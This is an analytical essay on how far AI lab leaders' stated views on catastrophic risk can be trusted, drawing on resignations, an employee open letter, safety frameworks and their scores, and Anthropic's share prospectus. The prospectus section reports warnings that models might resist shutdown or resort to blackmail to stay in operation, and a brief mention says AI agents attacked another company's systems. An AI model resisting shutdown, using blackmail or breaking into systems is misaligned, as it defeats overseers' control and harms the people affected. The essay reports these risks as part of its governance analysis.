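| Coxon | Colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "crunch time" and "endgame"; senior people voiced fear in private; he did not see Anthropic compromise safety | Executives soften their public words "to sound sensible"; pressure to race will force labs to cut corners; AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Axios, Axios, International Business Times |
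| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%; Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to find a plan | Axios |
| Marks | More senior employees tend to be more worried; researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them | Extinction could happen in the next few years; companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals | Axios, Nolan |

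Hubinger's best-supported claim is that Anthropic lacks a plan, because he runs the team that would be expected to have one. His percentage is a personal judgement, but it is more precise than any estimate a leader has offered because it is tied to a specific event and deadline. It excludes today's models, which he considers low-risk; he worries instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build their successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The figure is also not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

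Coxon's claim about executives is harder to check. He names none of them and quotes none of their private remarks, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios offers some support. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned", but they also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Even if Coxon reports the remarks accurately, he is guessing at why the executives speak differently in public. They may be hiding their fear, or they may just choose their words more carefully in public than they do in private after a bad day.

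Suppose he is right, and a leader who says 10% in public privately believes 25%. How much this should change an observer's view of the leader's risk tolerance depends on the counterfactual risk, *q*. If *q* stays at 5%, the extra value that would justify building, *b* in the earlier model, rises from about 0.06 to about 0.27. The leader is then accepting far more danger for the company's sake than outsiders knew. But a leader who is privately more frightened of AI in general will probably also be more frightened of what competitors would build. If *q* rises to 20% along with the private estimate, the required *b* is still only about 0.07. A higher private estimate therefore means that the public one was too low, but it may not be evidence about the leader's risk tolerance.

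Coxon's remarks about competitors are more useful here because he had worked at two of the labs. He said Anthropic's staff believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk. He told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pressing ahead. This suggests that people at Anthropic may overestimate *q*. But he also told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (quoted in Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). That supports part of Anthropic's case for staying in the race, though Coxon thinks the case is not good enough.

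Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay as opposite verdicts on that case. But the difference between their jobs may also explain their choices. Coxon worked on pretraining, which made models more capable, while Hubinger works on alignment, which is meant to make them safer. Two people who agreed about every probability could make these same choices, each to reduce the risk.

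Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic when he did. Employees must stay for six months before their shares are theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he means what he says, though it doesn't make his predictions more accurate. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so anyone who believes that talk of doom raises the value of AI companies could argue that he stands to gain from it. But if he were spreading fear for money, he would have done better to wait two months for his Anthropic shares.

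### How the companies replied

Anthropic told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, and said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace at which they release powerful models. This does not contradict Hubinger, because a company can have the strongest safeguards in its industry and still have no plan for superintelligence. The statement also does not address Coxon's charge that executives say one thing to the press and another to their colleagues. Amodei said on CNN that Coxon was criticising the industry and not Anthropic, which fits the *WIRED* interview better than it fits the resignation post.

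Coxon made a different accusation against OpenAI, writing that many of its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, OpenAI's decisions may reflect a low risk estimate as much as a high risk tolerance. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Its leaders had answered a similar criticism in 2024, when Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left and complained about the company's priorities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

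People were also suspicious of Hubinger's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two popular theories, that the post was a disastrous gaffe or that Anthropic was marketing fear weeks before a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The gaffe theory assumes that the company did not want him to say it, which would make the statement more believable.

### The employees' letter

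Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand people at nearly a dozen AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of that work.

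The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admires the letter partly because people could sign it without thinking that the time to intervene had come and without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Like the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, the letter gives no probability, and unlike that statement, it does not mention extinction. A signature is therefore weak evidence of the signatory's risk estimate or risk tolerance.

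The letter's signatories agreed that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This suggests that many employees share their leaders' public explanation for continuing to build, which makes it less likely that the leaders invented it for outsiders. The explanation could still be wrong, because colleagues who talk to each other every day can share a mistake.

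By the evening of its release on 28 July, the letter had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By September, Nolan put the total above 1,300. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign, so the list cannot show what share of a lab's staff agreed.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter were agreeing with their leaders. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, Shengjia Zhao, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also names two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as signatories. Altman told reporters that OpenAI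 had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Employees at other companies had less backing from their employers. Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment when CNN asked about the letter. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. A named signature from Meta or Google is therefore better evidence of personal conviction, unless the signatory was senior enough to have little to fear. The anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, may have feared their employers or simply wanted to avoid attention online.

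Like Amodei, Coxon signed the letter in the summer, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. By mid-September, Coxon had left the industry, while Amodei was telling CBS that Anthropic would keep releasing models.

### Musk v. Altman

Court cases can bring out material that no company would publish, because lawyers can force the other side to hand over documents and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went to trial in 2026. It set the chief executives of two frontier labs against each other over the founding of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with Musk's support.

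The dispute was about money and control. When Musk first took the stand, he said that "it's not okay to steal a charity", and that allowing it would destroy the foundation of charitable giving. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI replied in a public post that it had spent his $38 million in donations exactly as intended, and that he had taken a tax deduction for them but now wanted the court to treat them as an investment. Both sides therefore had much more reason to look for evidence about promises and ownership than about how likely the founders thought a catastrophe was.

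Earlier in the dispute, for example, OpenAI released an email that suited its case. OpenAI's founders recalled that Altman and Brockman had planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million. Musk wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". According to PC Gamer, OpenAI published the email in a letter from five co-founders that promised "some facts about our relationship with Elon". The email makes Musk less convincing when he complains that OpenAI later sought more money, because he had pressed for more himself at the start.

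The email is good evidence that Musk wanted the new lab to look like a serious contender, because he wrote it to colleagues long before the lawsuit. It does not show that he put speed before safety, because a careful lab would also have needed money. To learn how a founder weighed the two, an observer would need a document in which he gave up some of one for the other, such as a message agreeing to skip a safety test in order to launch sooner, or to delay a launch in order to finish the test. Musk's testimony has a similar limit, because he could deeply fear unsafe AI whether he meant to defend a charity or to damage a competitor of the company he now runs.

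Stock market listings produce another kind of legal record. Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so executives have to be more careful in a prospectus than on a podcast. But lawyers protect a company by listing every danger they can think of, so a paragraph on extinction would show only that the lawyers had considered the possibility.

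### Remarks at second hand

Some of the most striking evidence about leaders' views is secondhand. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly thinks that AI could kill everyone and does not much mind. Lovely attributes this to multiple independent sources, and writes that Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense" and as "speciesist", meaning unfairly biased towards one's own species. Page reportedly sees superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution".

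If the reports are accurate, Page does not regard human extinction as a total loss and could accept an enormous risk of it without seeing that as much of a sacrifice. A p(doom) figure could not show this. Several sources are more reliable than one, but people tend to repeat the most shocking line of a conversation and forget the joke or argument that led to it. Page also does not run Google, so even an exact transcript would be little evidence of how Pichai or Hassabis weighs the same risk.

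A milder story about Zuckerberg comes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as Lovely recounts it. Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and asked him to tone down his talk of extinction. He brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help make the case. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook "would do the world harm" with their push into AI.

This account counts against the theory that big technology companies spread fears of extinction on purpose, since one of their leaders was trying to stop them. His private request agreed with the dismissive answer he gave in public two years later, so it does not expose a hidden fear. The meeting does not show whether he thought the danger was imaginary or thought it was real but valued his company more, because either view would have given him good reason to complain about the effect on lawmakers.

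Lovely also asked an unnamed employee at one of the leading AI companies whether the founders took extinction seriously. The employee claimed to have discussed it in very private settings "with basically everyone relevant", and wrote back: "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This is more direct evidence than a story passed down over ten years, and "usually" is a sensible qualification, though it leaves open who the exceptions are. The reply agrees with what Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said in 2026. However, all four worked at AI companies, and people who have spent years on a founder's project may be inclined to think the founder sincere.

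### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public are a biased sample of a lab's staff, because they are probably more worried than colleagues who stay, or less persuaded that staying helps. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence at technology companies, in which idealistic employees meet obstacles, some of them speak out, and the company breaks up their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Employees who never met an obstacle have less to tell a reporter. Employees who stay are a biased sample in the other direction, because the people most troubled by the company's course have left. Hubinger's statement therefore deserves particular weight, because he says both that the danger is grave and that his employer is doing its best, and neither group would find both claims convenient.

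Money can keep people quiet or delay what they say. Axios observes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. An employee waiting for their company to list at a valuation near $2 trillion has a strong reason not to say anything that might disrupt the listing. Contracts can have the same effect. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They asked the labs to drop any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, The Hill reported. Where such terms apply, outsiders cannot conclude from a lack of public complaints that employees have no concerns.

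Old emails and remembered conversations are weak evidence of what a leader thinks now, as is Altman's 2015 blog post. The message about the $100 million and Zuckerberg's meeting with Musk both date from before 2016, when no lab had a chatbot to sell and nobody had seen an AI agent break into another company. Views can change in much less time than has passed since then, as Amodei's did on slowing down.

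## Risk limits in written policies, and how outsiders grade them

Leaders rarely say how much risk they would accept, but their companies can state it in a safety framework. A framework commits the whole company, not just one executive, and outsiders can compare each version with the last. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six others had made the same promise but published no framework. A framework can also have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

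### What a stated limit would look like

A complete limit would name a harm and the highest probability of it that the company will accept. For example, a company could promise that its models will add no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, give two reasons for wanting such a number. First, a company without one still accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine how much. Second, a company cannot quietly raise a number it has published.

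The company could also use the number to work out how good its safeguards have to be. Suppose that without safeguards, a model able to help build biological weapons would create a 2% chance per year of an attack with them. To meet the limit of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, the safeguards must remove 97.5% of the risk. If the company estimates from tests that they remove only 90%, the remaining risk is 0.2%, four times the limit, and the company should not release the model.

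Companies publish the capabilities that would trigger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves, but not a numerical risk limit such as 1 in 2,000. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick a model that succeed.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for not publishing the 2%, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, whereas aviation and nuclear power refined their practices over decades of accidents. The excuse does not apply to the limit itself, because a company can say what chance of mass death it would accept before it knows how close it is to that limit, just as a patient can say what risk of dying they would accept from an operation before a surgeon has estimated it.

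### What five companies wrote

The table compares five labs' frameworks. The limits come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored. The other columns also draw on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers saw evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Limit | Who may accept the remaining risk | What loosens the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability levels, each with required safeguards; no probability | A Responsible Scaling Officer has a documented role, and outsiders review risk reports | Competitors with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards; since February 2026 the pause itself depends on competitors |
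| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels; severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no probability | The company's leaders, who can override its Safety Advisory Group | Competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" tied to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define | Unclear; no named body can halt a release independently of executives | Discretionary wording; a reviewer considers its earlier pause commitments void |
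| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent; no probability | The board has no specified power over releases | The limit covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism; no probability | No defined decision-maker | xAI "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

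xAI's limit looks much stricter than OpenAI's, since it starts at a hundred deaths and not at thousands. Without probabilities, though, nobody can tell which company accepts more risk. xAI could be willing to run a 10% chance of an attack that kills 200 people, which amounts to 20 expected deaths, while OpenAI might refuse even a 0.01% chance of one that kills 5,000, which amounts to half a death. The reverse is just as possible.

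One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself does use a precise figure. It is crossed when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. The figure makes it easier to tell when the threshold has been crossed, but it measures the speed of research, not how much danger OpenAI would accept at that speed.

The frameworks are weakest on loss of control, the concern behind much of the leaders' talk of extinction. xAI sets no risk tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to its capability levels for misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it considers those levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

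Who decides matters more when the limit is vague. If OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety, the company's real limit is whatever those leaders will tolerate, which outsiders can't learn from the framework.

### How the 2025 study scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

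The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal with methods their own industry already uses, but they would still fall far short of the standard the researchers borrowed from older industries.

Every company except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored below 10% for defining its risk tolerance. Each score combines several criteria, and companies were more willing to name the disasters they fear than to say how likely a disaster must be before they stop. Meta earned 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, and OpenAI and xAI earned 50% each. But no company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and almost none scored anything for asking outside experts or the public how much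 risk would be acceptable.

The authors make clear that the study measures promises on paper. A cautious company that publishes little can score below a careless one that writes well, and a company can score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything. This focus on written promises partly explains why Meta edged ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

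xAI's record shows how far paper and practice can diverge. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. It had also promised to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the customary report. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them. It does mean that a reader of the final text alone would never know that there had been anything to cross.

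The Future of Life Institute credits all five labs in the table with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but some of the provisions it praises, such as Google DeepMind's coverage of manipulation, were already in the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic has made the clearest change since then by replacing version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the May 2025 text that scored 34%.

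### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues gave this commitment 50%, the joint highest score for a promise to stop. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. One of the institute's reviewers describes the new position as "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

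Version 2.2 already contained the argument for such a condition. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be ...", and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic still reasons this way about slowing down. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is often critical of the labs, takes the prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

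In the earlier model, this argument concerns the counterfactual risk, *q*, and a higher *q* raises the total risk a leader will accept. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have dropped the pledge because they had become more pessimistic about their rivals, without becoming more willing to gamble. Commercial pressure would also explain the change, and readers can't tell from the policy's text which explanation is right.

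Other companies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's framework lets the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. Meta's limit applies only to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market could fall outside it. One of the institute's reviewers found the same weakness in "all the developers", writing that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

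Critics mainly object that one lab's use of these clauses gives other labs grounds to use theirs. Suppose that four labs each run a 1% risk of catastrophe and a fifth runs 5%. If the risks are independent, the total is about 9%. Each of the four can say that, given the fifth lab's behavior, relaxing its own safeguards to the same level would add less than four percentage points. If all four do so, the total rises to about 23%, though each lab added only a small part of the increase and can point to the others.

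The reviewers therefore wanted the pause to be a "genuine and unilateral red line", and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a harsher comment published by the Future of Life Institute, another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the clauses, which permit a company to proceed in some circumstances but do not state a plan to do so.

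Anthropic's defenders can rightly reply that a pledge the company would break under pressure was worth little, and that withdrawing it in public is more honest. But even a pledge it might have broken gave Anthropic a reason to stop, because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Under the new version, Anthropic can continue without breaking its word, so outsiders have lost both a restraint on the company and a test to judge it by.

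### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than written policies. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided how much, for example, a whistleblowing policy should count relative to a company's legal structure. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

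| Company | Study: overall | Study: defining risk tolerance | Index: overall | Index: safety frameworks | Index: existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | F | D | F |

Anthropic leads both overall rankings but scored lower than xAI for defining its risk tolerance. A company can have better tests and security and a clearer chain of responsibility than its rivals, but still reveal less about how much risk it would accept.

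The index and the study are not independent, because SaferAI supplied the institute with its own indicators and underlying evidence on safety frameworks. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but any agreement between the index and the study that the frameworks are vague is based largely on the same passages.

The index's summary says that no company exceeds C- for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people. This is true but confusing, because the highest grade in the table is D+. The text also gives OpenAI an overall C+, while the table gives it a C. The table is probably right, because the institute appears to round down. Anthropic received a C+ with 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

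One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", directly assesses whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outside audiences. It rewards candour, which is valuable, but a candid leader may have any level of risk tolerance. An executive who announces a 25% chance of catastrophe and keeps building would do better on it than one who quietly cancels a dangerous model. The indicator is also one of ten in its area, and reviewers graded only the area as a whole.

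The reviewers also judged that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial and political conduct. They contrasted Demis Hassabis's public statements with the conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, the Californian law on frameworks, for reversing its position on legislation in Illinois within a month, and for its connection to the political action committee Leading the Future. At xAI, they found little engagement with policy apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill.

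Much of this evidence is about lobbying, and a company can oppose a particular law without being indifferent to catastrophe. Hassabis also runs only one part of Google and may have little control over its lobbyists. The evidence against OpenAI is stronger, because Altman runs the whole company. The reviewers regard Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive, but it withdrew its pause pledge, so its stated commitments have also proved unreliable.

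The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and this influences its grading criteria. Companies gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and for answering the institute's own questionnaire. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that advocates regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Reviewers who think the danger is remote would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The evidence behind the grades is easier to trust, because the institute publishes what it gave the reviewers, including the companies' own answers. That evidence ends at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Amodei called for a slower pace.

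### ControlAI's list of broken promises

*Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, is more openly accusatory. It compares statements by Amodei and Altman with what they or their companies later did. The page is undated, but its valuations of Anthropic at $18.4 billion and OpenAI at $80 billion suggest it was written around 2024.

ControlAI's most serious charge against Anthropic is that the company said it would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claiming that it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The statement and the release both concern capabilities, and a more capable model puts pressure on competitors to catch up, which may raise the risk for everyone. ControlAI also contrasts Amodei's support for government testing of AI with lobbying against the tests and audits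 that California proposed. This contrast is weaker, because someone can favour testing and still dislike a particular bill, and Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California and New York.

One entry on Altman compares his words with his company's actions, contrasting his professed support for regulation with OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the European Union's rules. Others only compare his "lights out for all of us" remark with milder things he said later. A change of tone may mean that he changed his mind, or that he was later describing the likely outcome instead of the worst one.

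ControlAI chose only pairs that clash, so its list can't show how often these leaders keep their word. The list is useful as a starting point for someone who will look up both halves of each pair and search for cases where the leaders kept their word.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A share prospectus is the only one of these documents that a company writes under threat of lawsuits from people who rely on it. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI filed confidentially that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported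 that OpenAI was not expected to list before 2027.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1. Boston 25 News, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. The subjects range from human extinction to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

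Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and operate it without enough safeguards and oversight. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company warns that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic also says that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because its models now contribute to its own research. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports an admission more relevant to risk tolerance: Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. None of these reports mentions a probability of catastrophe or a level of risk at which the company would stop.

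Before Anthropic's filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would describe the possibility of ending civilisation. The State of AI, a little-known website, predicted that the lawyers would present this risk as regulatory trouble, damage to the company's reputation and legal liability, because securities law is meant to warn investors that they might lose money. The prediction was largely right. Anthropic names existential risk in the filing, but repeatedly ends its warnings with the harm to its business.

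This reflects two meanings of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A prospectus covers the first kind. Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of its shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Those who bought shares chose to take that risk after 93 pages of warnings, but the people a catastrophe would harm had no such choice.

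Legal liability makes some parts of a prospectus more believable than others. Because lawyers list every danger they can think of, the warning about extinction is weak evidence that executives worry about it. A reassuring claim is more believable because the company may have to defend it in court. If Anthropic had written that its safeguards were adequate, or that it would stop development at a stated level of danger, that would have been much stronger evidence than the same words on a podcast. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic did not promise that its safeguards were adequate.

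Anthropic's written admission of the danger could still be used against it in court. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The admission could help those groups argue that Anthropic knew of the danger. But leaving it out would have exposed the company to claims from its own shareholders, so including it was probably the safer choice.

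Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. These disclosures are more revealing than the warnings because they show a dangerous activity that Anthropic intends to pursue and what it fears would happen otherwise.

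The S-1 also helps show who accepts the remaining risk. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. The founders' private gains, which form part of *b* in the earlier model, are now partly visible too. The founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering at $83 each, for about $1.96 billion. This does not show how much the money influenced their decisions.

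On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more than the prospectus does in Mowshowitz's account. In a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about competitors. Taken literally, this promise restores much of what version 3.0 of the scaling policy had removed nine months earlier. But he did not say how much confidence would be enough, and he left Anthropic to decide when it had reached that level.

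## What releases, delays and pauses show

Amodei gave up nothing by making his promise on the day of the listing, and a chief executive who intended to race could have written the same message. On 30 November 2026, eleven days later, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay takes time that a company could have spent getting ahead of its competitors, so it should be better evidence of a leader's priorities than a message is. How much better depends on what the company gave up by delaying and what other reasons it had to delay.

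### Why cost makes a signal believable

A statement that is easy to make cannot separate sincere leaders from insincere ones, because both benefit from making it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth *V* to a lab, since it attracts researchers and reassures regulators, and a cautious leader loses *c* by sending a signal while a reckless one loses *k*. Each will send the signal if *V* is greater than the loss. The cautious leader sends it and the reckless one stays silent only when *c* < *V* < *k*. For a post on X, *c* and *k* are both close to zero, so both leaders post and readers cannot tell which one is cautious.

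A delay is most informative about a leader's caution when the company could expect little praise for it, and a higher cost does not automatically make it more informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a six-week delay costs any lab $1 billion. A cautious leader values the lower risk of catastrophe at $800 million, which reduces their net cost to $200 million, while a less cautious leader places no value on it. If a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion, both leaders will delay, but if it is worth $500 million, only the cautious one will.

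*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this reasoning to AI. It used four signaling mechanisms, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost. Scholars of international relations already knew two, tying hands and sinking costs, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added installment costs and reducible costs.

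A leader who ties their hands, for example by publicly committing to test models before release, suffers a loss only if they break their word. Anthropic's pledge to pause worked this way until the company withdrew it. Sunk costs are those a company incurs at the start and cannot recover, such as spending on facilities for testing AI. Installment costs continue into the future, as they would if a company let outsiders continually verify its systems or accounted for how it used its chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can recover them later through its own conduct. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret, expensive research that may eventually pay for itself.

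Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments and found that all could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. These results concern what an audience believes, and an audience can believe a signal from someone who does not mean it. Anyone judging AI leaders therefore still has to ask whether a leader who did not mean the signal would also have sent it.

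*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET brief, classed Anthropic's delay in releasing its first chatbot, Claude, as an installment cost. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a product of similar ability. According to the brief, this showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appeared to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising a competitor. OpenAI may not have intended the release of ChatGPT to signal its attitude to risk, but the brief notes that signals can be unintentional, and competitors still had to decide how fast to respond.

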